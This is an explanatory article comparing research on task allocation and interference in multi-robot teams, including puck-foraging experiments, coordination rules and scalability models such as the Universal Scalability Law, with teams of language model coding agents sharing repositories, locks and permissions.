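# Task allocation lessons from multi-robot systems for teams of language model agents

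## What does it mean to divide tasks among robots, or among language model agents?

Task allocation is the problem of deciding which member of a team does which task. Roboticists have worked on it since the 1990s, when laboratories began to run several mobile robots in the same space. Software companies now face a version of it with teams of language model agents. These are programs, built on models such as Claude or GPT, that write code, look things up and run commands with little supervision. In both kinds of team, the members have to split up a job and can get in each other's way while doing it. Whether the robot research can predict what happens in agent teams depends on how alike the two are, which is easiest to judge from a concrete case of each.

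### Four robots and 27 pucks

A standard test for robot teams is foraging, in which robots search an area for scattered objects and carry them to a goal area. *Cooperative Mobile Robotics*, a survey of the field's early years by Cao, Fukunaga and colleagues, compares foraging to toxic waste cleanup, harvesting, and search and rescue. Foraging is a useful test because one robot could do the whole job alone, so an experimenter can add robots and see whether they help.

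In *Robust Behavior-Based Control for Distributed Multi-Robot Collection Tasks*, Goldberg and Matarić used four small robots, each with a two-fingered gripper, bump and infrared sensors, and a radio. The robots worked in a pen that measured 11 by 14 feet (about 3.4 by 4.3 metres) and held 27 small metal cylinders, called pucks. The goal area, called Home, was a quarter circle with a two-foot radius in one corner. A trial ended when the robots had brought 14 pucks Home.

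Every robot ran the same controller, a program of twelve simple behaviours. A robot wandered forward with random turns until its sensors detected something short enough to be a puck. It gripped the puck, lifted it, drove Home, let go, backed up, turned around and started again. An avoiding behaviour steered it away from obstacles, including other robots, and overrode most of the other behaviours. Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus, in *A Study of Marginal Performance Properties in Robotic Teams*, simulated the same cycle with three behaviours: wander, acquire and deliver.

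In this basic version each robot does the whole job, so no tasks are allocated. Goldberg and Matarić also built a version that divided the labour. Three robots dropped their pucks at a line near Home, and the fourth carried them the rest of the way. In another version the robots took turns delivering. A robot that found a puck stopped its motors, checked over the radio whether a teammate was already delivering, and waited if so.

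### Sixteen agents and one compiler

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model by itself only produces text. A tool is a program that the model can trigger by writing a request in a prescribed format, for example to read a file, run a command or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the job is finished or something stops it.

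Models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can use at once, and it serves as the agent's working memory. Each agent in a team has its own window, so it has access to information about a teammate's work only if that information enters its window through a message, a file or the output of a tool.

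Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a team of this kind from early 2026. Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set 16 agents running the company's Claude model to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can execute. Over two weeks the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. They all worked on one repository, a shared store of a project's files and their history, which the program git manages. Each agent had its own copy of the files in a sealed-off computing environment and went through the same cycle:

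1. The agent picks a task and writes a small text file named after it in a shared folder. This file is a lock, a marker that reserves something for one member until that member removes it.
2. The agent records the new file as a commit, which is a saved set of changes, and sends it to the shared repository. If a teammate has already claimed the same task, git refuses the second claim and the latecomer has to pick another task.
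3. The agent does the work in its own copy.
4. It fetches its teammates' latest commits and merges them with its own. Git can combine changes to separate parts of a file automatically. When two agents have changed the same lines in different ways, git reports a merge conflict, and someone has to decide what the lines should be. In this team the agent decides.
5. The agent sends the merged result to the shared repository and deletes the lock. A new session then starts with an empty context window.

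Course slides from UT Austin show a simplified version of this cycle as git commands, with separate commits to claim, finish and release the task. The lock covers only the name of the task, so two agents with different tasks can still change the same file, and neither will notice until one of them merges. The robots that took turns at Home also used a lock, in effect, but theirs covered the patch of floor they were competing for.

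### Tasks, utility and who decides

In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) define a task as a subgoal that is necessary for the team's overall goal and that robots can achieve independently of the other subgoals. It may be a single event, such as delivering a package to a room, or go on indefinitely, such as watching a building's entrance. They call independence a strong assumption, and it rules out tasks that must happen in a certain order. Collecting pucks satisfies it fairly well, but writing code often doesn't, since an agent can't test a function that nobody has written. The team feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, therefore lets one task depend on another. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, no agent can claim a task until the team has completed the tasks it depends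 on.

To choose among members, a team needs some estimate of how well each would do. Gerkey and Matarić call this estimate utility. For a robot R and a task T, it is the expected quality of the result minus the expected cost, both on the same scale:

U(R,T) = Q(R,T) − C(R,T), if R can do T and the quality exceeds the cost; otherwise U(R,T) = 0.

In their example, robot A can do a task with quality 20 at cost 10, and robot B can do it with quality 15 at cost 5. Both have a utility of 10, so the team has no reason to prefer either. A third robot with quality 12 and cost 15 would have a utility of zero and drop out. If the task is to map a building, quality might be the accuracy of the map and cost the battery power the trip uses.

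Utility estimates are inexact because sensors are noisy and the surroundings change, so an "optimal" allocation is only the best one possible given what the team knows. Factors left out of the estimate can also do harm. Gerkey and Matarić call these omissions externalities, a term from economics, and warn that the effects can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic". For example, a language model agent leaves out an externality if it counts the tokens it will use but ignores the damage its edits may do to a teammate's work.

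The team then has to turn estimates into assignments. Under central allocation, one planner collects information about all the members and assigns the tasks. In an auction, members bid for tasks and a fixed rule determines the winners. Members can also choose their own tasks, as Carlini's agents did. How hard it is to find a good assignment depends on the type of problem, such as whether a task needs one robot or several.

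In agent teams, the central planner is usually an orchestrator, an agent that divides the job, hands out tasks and collects results. Carlini used no orchestrator. In Claude Code, the session that starts the team is the orchestrator, called the "team lead", but its teammates may also claim the next free task themselves. Lin describes both arrangements at Cursor, a company that makes programming software, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. In one design, agents of equal status claimed tasks through a shared file. In a later one, planner agents created the tasks and worker agents carried them out.

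### What the members share

Shared state is whatever several members of a team can read or change, and it lets them cooperate without talking. Cao and colleagues point out that robots that cannot send messages can still affect one another through their surroundings, which work as a kind of shared memory. A code repository works the same way for agents. One agent leaves a function, a lock or a page of notes, and others come across it later.

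Clashes also arise from shared state. Cao and colleagues trace conflict between robots to the need to share space, objects or communication media. The resulting interference is the time or effort that team members spend avoiding clashes, waiting for teammates or resolving clashes. Researchers have measured it in several ways, the simplest of which is counting collisions.

| Team | What members share | What a clash looks like |
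|---|---|---|
| Robots | Floor space | Two robots head for the same spot, and one or both have to turn away |
| Robots | Doorways | One robot blocks the opening while others wait |
| Robots | Radio channels | Messages crowd each other out or arrive late |
| Agents | Files | One agent overwrites another's changes, or a merge conflict arises |
| Agents | Databases | An agent acts on a record that a teammate has since changed |
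| Agents | Rate limits (caps on requests to a service in a given period) | One agent uses up the allowance and the others' requests fail |
| Agents | Budgets | Tokens or money that one agent spends are no longer available to the rest |
| Agents | Credentials (passwords and access keys) | One agent's action counts as the action of everyone who holds the key |

This depends partly on how the designer sets up the team. Carlini gave each agent a separate copy of the files. Teammates in Claude Code do not get separate copies, and Anthropic advises users to assign each teammate different files to edit.

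The robots in the puck pen have no real equivalent of an agent's credentials. A robot's body largely determines what it can do, so a robot without a gripper can't pick up a puck. An agent's abilities depend much more on its permissions, meaning the actions and resources it is technically able and authorised to use. An operator can expand a whole team's permissions with one setting. In Claude Code, teammates start with the lead's permission mode, with one exception, and users can change a teammate's mode only after it has started. If the lead runs with permission checks switched off, so do all its teammates.

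### Where the comparison could break down

The most obvious difference between robots and language model agents is that robots have bodies. *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots* attributes interference to competition for space between robots, which take up space themselves. Such conflicts slow robots immediately. Two agents can edit copies of the same file at the same time without slowing each other down, and the conflict appears only when they merge their changes. That may be hours later, after other work has come to depend on both versions.

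Agents are also easy to copy. Cao and colleagues, writing when a laboratory could study perhaps 10 to 20 robots, complained that a fleet was hard to keep in working order. An operator can start another agent in seconds, and Lin reports running hundreds at once on one project. But copies of one model may share the same blind spots, and they may well pick the same task if given the same instructions. Foraging robots with identical controllers still behave differently from one another because they start from different places and turn at random.

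The puck-collecting robots respond to teammates in ways their programmers fixed in advance, so no message from a teammate can give them a new goal. Language model agents work through text, so a teammate's message can change what an agent does next, and that message may be ambiguous or wrong. As a precaution, Anthropic's Claude Code tells the receiving agent that a message came from another Claude session and not from the user, and a teammate cannot give consent on the user's behalf.

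Robots and language model agents also produce their bids differently. A robot typically calculates its bid from a formula, such as the distance from its estimated position to the target. The estimate may be off, but the error comes from sensors and maps that engineers can test. When an orchestrator asks a language model agent how likely it is to succeed, the agent answers by generating more text, and it may misjudge its own ability. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) describes an auction for language models and tools, designed with this problem in mind, that uses calibrated competence instead of raw confidence. Calibration here means adjusting stated confidence to match actual success, so the auction treats a model that claims 90% but succeeds 60% of the time as 60% likely to succeed.

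Because agents are software, the theory of distributed computing (many machines working on one problem) might seem a better guide than robotics. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes that case. It lists four properties that agent teams share with networks of computers: members see only part of the whole, work at the same time, exchange messages and make errors. Robot teams have these properties too, although the basic puck collectors needed no messages. The paper also describes two limits of the analogy. Agents communicate in natural language instead of fixed protocols, and a failed agent may keep producing plausible but wrong work, whereas a failed computer usually stops or returns corrupted data. Both limits apply equally to the comparison with robots.

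### What would count as a successful prediction

A robot result can carry over to agents in a weak or a strong sense. In the weakest sense, the effect only has the same direction. Suppose that a robot team has a critical team size, beyond which adding a member lowers the team's total output. If agent teams also have a critical size, the result carries over in this weakest sense. This is only modest evidence for the comparison, because theories that don't involve robots predict the same thing. Fred Brooks, for example, wrote that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later.

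The comparison between robot teams and agent teams is stronger if an effect they share also has the same cause, which can be tested by removing the supposed cause. Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated robots that could pass through one another to see how a team would perform without competition for space. The equivalent test for agents would be to give each one files that no teammate can touch. If output still falls as the team grows, something other than clashes over files must be responsible, perhaps having to read everyone's messages.

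The strongest test of an analogy is whether the same numbers hold in both fields. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested their own analogy this way by comparing the completion times of teams of one to five agents with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing that gives the greatest possible speed-up when only part of a job can run in parallel. If half of a job has to run in sequence, for example, the law allows at most a doubling of speed, however many agents join.

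Some numbers in robotics are mathematical guarantees, not measurements. For instance, an allocation method with a competitive factor of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible total utility. The proof doesn't depend on the robots' hardware, so it also covers language model agents if they meet its assumptions. For results like these, the most important assumptions to check are that tasks are independent and that the utility estimates measure what they are supposed to.

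## How do robots in a team get in each other's way?

Robots that share a floor lose time when they run into each other. In *Interference as a Tool for Designing and Evaluating Multi-Robot Controllers*, Goldberg and Matarić (1997) measured interference as the time robots spend colliding and used it to compare controllers. They knew that robots can also interfere without touching, for example when one undoes another's work, but concentrated on physical contact.

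In their later experiments with four robots and 27 pucks, Goldberg and Matarić counted collisions and recorded where each one happened. Under the basic controller, collisions piled up near Home, where several robots tried to deliver pucks at once. Two robots can collide only if they are in the same place at the same time, so a designer can separate them either in time or in space. The version in which robots took turns separated them in time: if two robots had pucks, the one with the higher rank delivered first. The version with three searchers and one carrier separated them in space. These are the averages over five trials of each version:

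| Version | Collisions per trial | Time to bring 14 pucks Home | Share of time spent avoiding obstacles | Total distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 16.4 | 549 seconds | 27% | 145 metres |
| Taking turns | 12.6 | 1,081 seconds | 22% | 190 metres |
| Searchers and carrier | 20 | 1,447 seconds | 32% | 374 metres |

Both changes reduced collisions near Home, as intended, but made the team much slower. In the turn-taking version, the radio check before each delivery took about 16 seconds, even when no teammate wanted to use Home. The searchers and the carrier collided less near Home but more often elsewhere in the pen. The basic version had the most collisions per minute (1.8, against 0.7 with turn-taking and 0.8 with a carrier) but still finished first. Collision rate is therefore a poor guide to speed, partly because it leaves out the time that robots spend standing still.

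### Counting avoidance as well as contact

In *A Study of Scalability Properties in Robotic Teams*, Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus first measured interference by collisions, but found that this failed for cautious robots. Some of their simulated robots backed away from teammates and never touched one, so the measure showed no interference, yet adding more of them eventually lowered the team's output.

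They therefore widened the measure to all the time a robot spends dealing with collisions, "real or imaginary", including planning a new route beforehand or recovering afterwards. By this measure, a robot can interfere with itself. Under one of the methods they tested, a robot working alone sometimes slowed down to pick up a puck, registered its lack of movement as a blockage and began an escape manoeuvre. It delivered 8.7 pucks per trial, about two fewer than a lone robot using any of the other methods.

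The main experiment used the foraging task, on a simulated field of about 5 by 5 metres with the home area in the centre. The field held 40 pucks, half of which moved around at random. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested teams of 1 to 30 robots and counted how many pucks each team delivered in nine minutes. They ran 100 trials for every combination of team size and method, 24,000 in all, with new random starting positions each time. The robots could not communicate, and they differed only in their coordination method, the rule for dealing with a teammate nearby. There were eight of these methods (a step is one cycle of the simulated controller):

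| Method | What a robot does when a teammate is in the way |
|---|---|
| Gothru | Drives straight through the teammate, which is possible only in simulation |
| Stuck | Nothing, so it may stay blocked |
| Timeout | Nothing at first; after 100 steps with little movement, it wanders at random for 150 steps |
| Noise | Steers away, with a random element in its direction |
| Repel Fix | Backs away for 100 steps, as does the teammate |
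| Repel Rand | Backs away for a random time of 1 to 200 steps, as does the teammate |
| Aggression | Chooses at random between driving on and backing away for 100 steps |
| Bucket Brigade | Drops its puck, backs up for 25 steps and starts to wander again |

Robots using Aggression repeated the random choice at every step, so despite the name, at least one of them backed away before they touched.

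Only teams using Gothru, in which robots could pass through each other, improved all the way up to 30 robots. Every other method had a critical team size, beyond which output fell. Output peaked at about 21 pucks with 3 robots under Stuck, which involves no coordination, and at about 31 pucks with 10 robots under Aggression. Teams of 10 robots delivered an average of 35.62 pucks under Gothru but 8.58 under Stuck, fewer than the 11 or so that a single robot delivered alone.

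Past the peak, output often fell steeply and then levelled off. Large Bucket Brigade teams still delivered about 12 pucks, while large Noise and Stuck teams delivered about 4. No real method was best at every size. Noise takes little time to carry out and was the most productive method in teams of up to seven. In larger teams, robots using Noise could no longer resolve clashes by steering away, and interference grew exponentially. Aggression took more time from the start, but its interference grew only in proportion to the number of robots, so it did better in large teams.

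Rosenfeld and colleagues then reran the trials and logged interference using their wider definition. Robots delivered fewer pucks under methods with more interference, with an average correlation of -0.94 over the full range of team sizes (-1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because a robot avoiding a teammate is not collecting pucks. To test whether interference caused the drop in output, they had to remove it.

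### Removing the shared destination

Rosenfeld and colleagues did this by changing one rule. A puck now counted as delivered as soon as a robot had it, so robots no longer had to bring pucks to the home area. The field, the pucks and the number of trials stayed the same. They tested seven of the eight methods, leaving out Bucket Brigade because it makes no sense when pucks don't have to be carried anywhere. The peak disappeared for all seven. Output kept rising with team size, although each extra robot added less than the one before, and there was very little interference.

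This is the most important result of the study. The same number of robots worked in the same field, so crowding alone cannot explain why output fell in the first experiment. Output fell because the robots all had to reach the same small area. The change also spared each robot the drive home, so it removed traffic on the way to the home area as well as the queue around it. But both are forms of competition for space that would not occur without a shared destination.

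Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in a second task. They placed 1 to 23 robots in a simulated room measuring 1.5 by 1.5 metres, with an exit just wide enough for one robot, and timed how long the first robot took to get out. Small teams took a long time to find the exit, and large teams blocked it. Every method except Gothru stopped improving beyond some team size, such as 5 robots for Repel Fix and 10 for Noise. The methods also ranked differently than in foraging. Backing away, which had worked well there, did badly in this task, and Timeout was the best method in teams of more than 13. When the researchers doubled the length and width of the room and widened the exit, extra robots always helped.

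Robots can also create a bottleneck by calling each other to one place. In *Communication strategies in Multi-Robot Search and Retrieval*, Rybski, Larson and colleagues used four real LEGO robots. A robot that found a target while already carrying one stopped and switched on a light to attract its teammates. The researchers estimated from the robots' speed and camera range that average interference time rose from 1 second when the light stayed on for 10 seconds to 14 seconds when it stayed on for 30. None of the signalling methods finished the job significantly faster than no signalling, although completion times appeared to vary less with signalling.

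### Using a costly rule only when a cheap one fails

Since Noise worked best in small teams and Aggression in large ones, Rosenfeld and colleagues combined them. A robot using the composite method first steered away slightly when a teammate came within two robot radii. If the teammate still came within one radius, the robot switched to Aggression. The robots needed no messages or central control, because each one responded only to its distance from the nearest teammate.

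The composite teams delivered significantly more pucks than teams using either method alone. In teams of 20, nearly all the Noise robots were dealing with collisions throughout the trial, and the Aggression robots spent more than half their time on them. The composite robots resolved collisions faster. In the room with the narrow exit, the researchers combined Noise with Timeout, so that a robot tried to avoid collisions and wandered at random only if it got stuck. This removed the critical team size, at least up to the 23 robots that fit in the room.

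*Adaptive Robot Coordination using Interference Metrics* by Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus reports that the best time for a robot to back away from a teammate depends on the size of the team. It was 50 steps in teams of up to 10 robots, but 500 steps in teams of 20 to 30. Robots that back away too briefly soon meet again and have to repeat the manoeuvre, while those that back away for too long waste time they could spend collecting.

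They then let each robot adjust the time itself. The robot keeps a number V, its estimate of how crowded the field is, and backs away for V steps. At every step it updates the estimate:

- if a collision seems likely, V increases by an amount W_up;
- if not, V decreases by an amount W_down.

Robots using this rule delivered an average of 24.5 pucks across all team sizes, compared with 23.0 for the best fixed time. A similar rule for Timeout raised the average from 17.6 to 19.2. These gains are modest, and the researchers had to find suitable values for V, W_up and W_down by trial and error. The main benefit is that an operator doesn't need to know the team's size in advance or reprogram the robots when one breaks down.

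### Deciding who goes first

All of these methods except Bucket Brigade let robots go anywhere and treat them as equals when they meet. A priority rule instead determines which of two robots gives way. *Rage Amongst the Machines* (Zuluaga, 2005) describes a contest that Vaughan and colleagues devised for robots that block each other in a doorway or corridor. Both robots back away, and each has a minimum distance at which it will tolerate the other. The robot with the shorter distance, considered the more aggressive, drives forward first, while the other keeps retreating until there is room to pass.

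Vaughan and colleagues set each robot's level of aggression at random, by a fixed ranking, or by how much free space it could detect. Teams completed more trips when a contest made one robot give way than when there was no contest, but the choice among the three methods made no measurable difference.

Zuluaga made a robot's aggression proportional to the time it had already spent in the narrow area, because a robot that has almost crossed a corridor wastes much more work by backing out than one that has just entered. In simulations with six robots, this worked better than picking the winner at random. An earlier version, based on the effort a robot had put into its whole trip, helped only under special circumstances.

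But the contest takes time. Mitra and Shell, in *Cost, Precision, and Task Structure in Aggression-based Arbitration for Minimalist Robot Cooperation*, sent two real robots, each 33 centimetres wide, in opposite directions through a passage 53 centimetres wide. Contests were slowest when the robots met near the middle of a long passage, where the outcome matters least because both have travelled about the same distance. A fixed ranking did better in long passages because it immediately decided which robot would give way.

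A fixed ranking creates a different problem because the lower-ranked robot may never get through. In one of Mitra and Shell's simulations, the higher-ranked robot finished more than 15 laps while its teammate made no progress. They also tried a compromise in which a robot gives up as soon as it starts to lose ground. The first exchange predicted the winner of the full contest about 90% of the time, so most of the contest was unnecessary.

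### Keeping robots apart

Designers can also prevent many of these encounters by giving each robot its own territory. In *Territorial multi-robot task division*, Schneider-Fontán and Matarić (1998) did this with four real robots and resized the territories if a robot broke down. Someone has to know the layout of the area in advance to draw the borders. Territories also limit the size of the team. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that in an earlier territorial study by the same researchers, teams of three did best and adding more robots hurt performance.

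If robots stay in their own territories, they have to hand over objects at the borders, a method roboticists call a bucket brigade. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested a dynamic version without fixed borders, in which a robot dropped its puck wherever it met a teammate. This worked fairly well in very large teams, but in teams of two to six, the teammate sometimes failed to pick up the puck, which wasted the time spent on the handover. Shell and Matarić (2006), who simulated bucket brigades with hundreds of robots in *On foraging strategies for large-scale multi-robot systems*, caution that the method may not be suitable if picking up or dropping an object takes significant effort. Bucket brigades also don't help with tasks that have no object to pass on, such as searching a building.

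A related remedy is to split the task into stages and let robots move between them as needed. In *Interference Reduction Through Task Partitioning in a Robotic Swarm*, Pini, Brutschy and colleagues simulated teams of 1 to 40 robots that carried objects from a source to a nest. In the split version, harvesters brought objects to an exchange zone and passed them directly to storers, which carried them to the nest. A robot switched to the other job if it waited in the exchange zone longer than its own time limit, which was set at random at the start of the trial.

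To compare the two versions, Pini and colleagues added up the time lost in each:

C = T_int + T_part

Here T_int is the time robots spend avoiding obstacles, including each other, and T_part is the time they spend on handovers, which is mostly waiting. If the task isn't split, T_part is zero. Splitting the task therefore helps only if it reduces T_int by more than it increases T_part.

Whether splitting the task helped depended on the size of the team and the shape of the arena. With a nest 40 centimetres wide, a little over three times the width of a robot, teams of up to 13 did better without splitting the task. Larger teams did better with the task split, because congestion in the nest made the output of the unsplit version collapse. With a nest 1.6 metres wide, splitting the task brought no benefit in teams of fewer than 33. These results may overstate the benefit of splitting, because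 Pini and colleagues did not simulate the objects physically, so their robots could not fumble or drop one during a handover, as real robots can.

Mayya, Pierpaoli and Egerstedt (2018), in *Voluntary Retreat for Decentralized Interference Reduction in Robot Swarms*, propose a simpler way to relieve congestion, which is to have some of the robots leave. Under their algorithm, each robot decides for itself whether to stay in a crowded area and keep collecting or to move out of the way. The team loses the work of the robots that leave, so this helps only if those robots were reducing their teammates' output by more than they contributed.

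## Why does adding robots eventually reduce a team's output?

In a crowded team, a robot may slow its teammates down but still add more output than they lose. Each new robot then adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns, but the team's total still rises. Returns are negative when a new robot reduces the total. Suppose four robots deliver 20 pucks in a trial, five deliver 23 and six deliver 22. The fifth robot adds three pucks, fewer than the average of five for the first four, so returns are diminishing. The sixth reduces the total by one, so the critical team size is five.

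Output per robot falls in both cases, from 5 to 4.6 and then to 3.7, so it can't distinguish them. In *Guerrilla Performance Analysis for Robot Swarms*, Hamann, Aust and Reina recommend also calculating marginal performance, the team's output with N robots minus its output with N − 1, and comparing it with the cost of one more robot. An operator who pays for robots should stop adding them when the gain drops below the cost, which usually happens before the team reaches its critical size.

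Hamann and colleagues sort teams into three classes: those whose output grows in proportion to their size, those whose output levels off, and those whose output rises and then falls. The last class is the most common in research on swarms, which are large groups of simple robots without a central controller. Hamann and colleagues are suspicious of results in the first class, because the experimenter may have stopped adding robots before the team became crowded, or enlarged the working area along with the team.

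### A model of robots that search, carry and avoid each other

Lerman and Galstyan developed a model in *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots* that shows how interference can lead to either kind of return. It doesn't follow individual robots. It tracks the average number of robots doing each thing, much as a chemist tracks concentrations in a reaction. The version that Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg describe in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* has four states:

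- N_s robots are searching for pucks;
- N_h robots are homing, meaning that they are carrying a puck home;
- A_s robots are avoiding a teammate and will then resume searching;
- A_h robots are avoiding a teammate and will then resume homing.

These numbers add up to the team size, N. With M for the number of undelivered pucks, the model consists of four rate equations, which give the speed at which each quantity changes:

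dN_s/dt = −α_p N_s (M − N_h − A_h) − α_r N_s (N_s + N) + N_h/τ_h + A_s/τ

dN_h/dt = α_p N_s (M − N_h − A_h) − α_r′ N_h (N_h + N) + A_h/τ − N_h/τ_h

dA_h/dt = α_r′ N_h (N_h + N) − A_h/τ

dM/dt = −N_h/τ_h

The first equation describes how the number of searching robots changes. Its first term is the rate at which they find pucks. The expression in brackets is the number of pucks still on the floor, and α_p reflects how easily a robot detects one. The second term, the avoidance term, is the rate at which searching robots meet teammates and turn away. The last two terms add the robots that have just delivered a puck, after an average trip of τ_h seconds, and those that have finished avoiding a teammate, after an average of τ seconds.

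Harwell, Sylvester and Gini (2021) explain in *Characterizing the Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* why the avoidance term contains N_s + N, where N_s is the number of searching robots and N is the total number of robots. When two searching robots meet, both stop searching, so N_s drops by two. When a searching robot meets a teammate in any other state, N_s drops by one. The loss is therefore proportional to 2N_s plus the N − N_s other robots, which equals N_s + N.

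Homing robots have their own encounter rate, α_r′, because the area around home is more crowded. Lerman and colleagues also assume that interference lengthens the trip home:

τ_h = τ_0 (1 + α_r′ τ N)

Here τ_0 is the time the trip would take without teammates. They use τ_0 = 16 seconds, τ = 3 seconds, α_r = 0.04 and α_r′ = 0.08, which gives an average trip of 35 seconds in a team of five and 54 seconds in a team of ten.

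Now suppose that robots only have to collect pucks and never deliver them. They are then either searching or avoiding. The numbers settle when as many robots start avoiding as finish:

α_r N_s (N_s + N) = (N − N_s)/τ

As the team grows, N_s rises towards 1/(α_r τ), or about 8.3 robots, but never reaches it. Each new robot adds less searching than the last, so returns diminish but don't turn negative. *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots* reports the same pattern when the task is only to collect, with the group's performance improving less than proportionally with its size.

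Having to deliver pucks changes the result. The table compares the two tasks using the values above. In this simplified calculation, avoiding a teammate always takes 3 seconds, and a robot finds another puck immediately after delivering one.

| Robots in team | Collecting only: robots searching at any moment | Delivering home: pucks per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
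| 20 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 6.1 | 1.2 |

Deliveries peak because the trip home takes longer in a larger team. If it always took 16 seconds, deliveries would level off as collecting does, even though robots would still meet more often near home. In this model, more frequent clashes therefore reduce output only if the time lost per clash or per trip also rises with team size.

Lerman and colleagues simulated teams of one to ten robots with 20 pucks. The average time a robot took to avoid a teammate increased with team size, because robots in a crowd often needed several manoeuvres to get clear. When they compared their model with the simulations, they therefore let the avoidance time, τ, rise in proportion to the team size, N, and the completion times agreed well. A rising τ would eventually produce a peak in collecting too, but Rosenfeld and colleagues saw no such peak when they removed the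 home area from their simulations.

Lerman, Martinoli and Galstyan, in *A Review of Probabilistic Macroscopic Models for Swarm Robotic Systems*, report that the model fits well for teams of up to 20 robots. The longer robots take to avoid each other, the smaller the team that finishes fastest. The review lists the model's assumptions, including that robots act largely independently and are spread evenly over the floor. These assumptions are least realistic in crowded teams, where robots tend to clump together, so the model explains why output peaks better than it predicts how output falls after the peak. Harwell and colleagues add that researchers must fit five of the model's parameters to simulation data, which limits its use for predicting a team's performance in advance.

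The layout of the floor also matters. Sugawara and coworkers found that completion time for robots that didn't communicate was inversely proportional to their number, with no sign of a peak in performance. Lerman and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the position of home, which was in the centre of Sugawara's arena but at the edge of theirs. But a central home doesn't always prevent a peak, because Rosenfeld and colleagues also used one and still found critical team sizes.

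### Queueing and coordination

Computer engineers see the same rise and fall when they add processors to a machine. In 1993 Neil Gunther proposed a formula for it, the Universal Scalability Law, which Hamann and Reina (2021), in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, discuss alongside results from robot swarms:

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

C(N) is the speed-up, the output of N members divided by the output of one. The parameter a measures contention, the time members lose queueing for something they share. The parameter b measures what Gunther calls coherency delay, the overhead of keeping members coordinated. Contention grows with the number of other members. Coherency delay grows with N(N − 1), because every member may have to coordinate with every other.

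If b is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and the speed-up rises towards a ceiling of 1/a. If b is positive, the speed-up eventually falls. Take a = 0.05 and b = 0.005. For 14 members the calculation is:

C(14) = 14 / (1 + 0.65 + 0.91) ≈ 5.5

This is the peak. For twice as many members it is:

C(28) = 28 / (1 + 1.35 + 3.78) ≈ 4.6

A team of seven also reaches about 4.6, so three-quarters of the larger team adds no net output. Contention reduces output more than coordination does in teams of fewer than ten, while coordination reduces it more in larger teams.

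Setting the slope of the curve to zero gives the critical team size:

N = √((1 − a)/b)

In the example, the critical size is 13.8. Removing contention would raise the speed-up of 14 members from 5.5 to 7.3, but would raise the critical size only to 14.1. Halving b would raise it to between 19 and 20. A designer who wants to use more members therefore has to reduce the overhead that grows with the number of pairs, since shorter queues mainly help a team of the existing size.

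Gunther also tried to derive the formula from a classic queueing problem, in which one repairman fixes machines one at a time. If each repair takes S minutes, throughput can't exceed 1/S repairs per minute, however many machines there are. This explains why output levels off, but to make it fall, Gunther had to assume that repairs take longer as the queue grows. Hamann and Reina object that this assumption builds the slowdown into the model without explaining it. The foraging model has a similar weakness, because Lerman and colleagues assumed the longer trips and manoeuvres instead of deriving them. Their simulations do support the longer manoeuvres.

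The parameter names can also be misleading, because robots that never exchange a message can produce a curve with a positive b by blocking each other. A good fit shows that some overhead grows faster than the team, but an engineer still has to find out what causes it.

### When robots help each other

Some tasks are impossible for one robot. Lerman and colleagues describe stick-pulling experiments by Ijspeert and colleagues in which a robot could lift a stick only halfway out of its hole and had to wait for a second robot to pull it free. On such tasks, adding robots to a very small team can bring increasing returns, because a second robot reaches each waiting robot sooner. The Universal Scalability Law can represent this only with a negative value of a, which makes no sense if a measures queueing time. Hamann and Reina interpret negative values as the benefit of working together.

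Hamann (2013), in *Towards Swarm Calculus*, uses a formula with separate terms for cooperation and interference. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

P(N) = k N^p e^(−qN)

Hamann models the performance of a team of N robots as P(N) = kN^p e^(−qN), where k sets the scale. N^p represents the potential benefit of more robots. If p is greater than 1, doubling the team would more than double its output without interference. The factor e^(−qN) represents interference and shrinks by the same proportion with each added robot. Performance peaks at N = p/q. Hamann chose an exponential partly because one robot's avoidance manoeuvre can force several others to turn away, and partly because exponentials gave the best fit.

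The formula fits data from several tasks, including Lerman and Galstyan's foraging simulations. Hamann fitted it to the total output in those simulations, then used the interference factor to predict output per robot. This is a weak test, because output per robot is the total divided by the number of robots. A curve with so many adjustable parameters can also fit many data sets that rise and then fall, whatever the cause.

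The next table compares the formulas, again with a = 0.05 and b = 0.005. For Hamann's function, it uses p = 1 and q = 1/14, which give the same peak as the full law.

| Members | Speed-up with contention only (b = 0) | Universal Scalability Law | Hamann's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 14 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 28 | 11.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
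| 56 | 14.9 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

The last two columns are almost identical up to the peak. But at four times the critical size, the team keeps about half of its best output under Gunther's formula and a fifth under Hamann's. Measurements from small teams therefore can't show how badly an oversized team will do, so Hamann and colleagues advise experimenters to test the full range of sizes, including those beyond the peak.

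### When the average hides a collapse

All these formulas describe average output, which may be far from what any particular team achieves. Suppose half of a warehouse's robot teams deliver 10,000 items and the other half jam and deliver almost none. The average is about 5,000, but no team delivers close to that many. Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, found this kind of split in simulations of three tasks.

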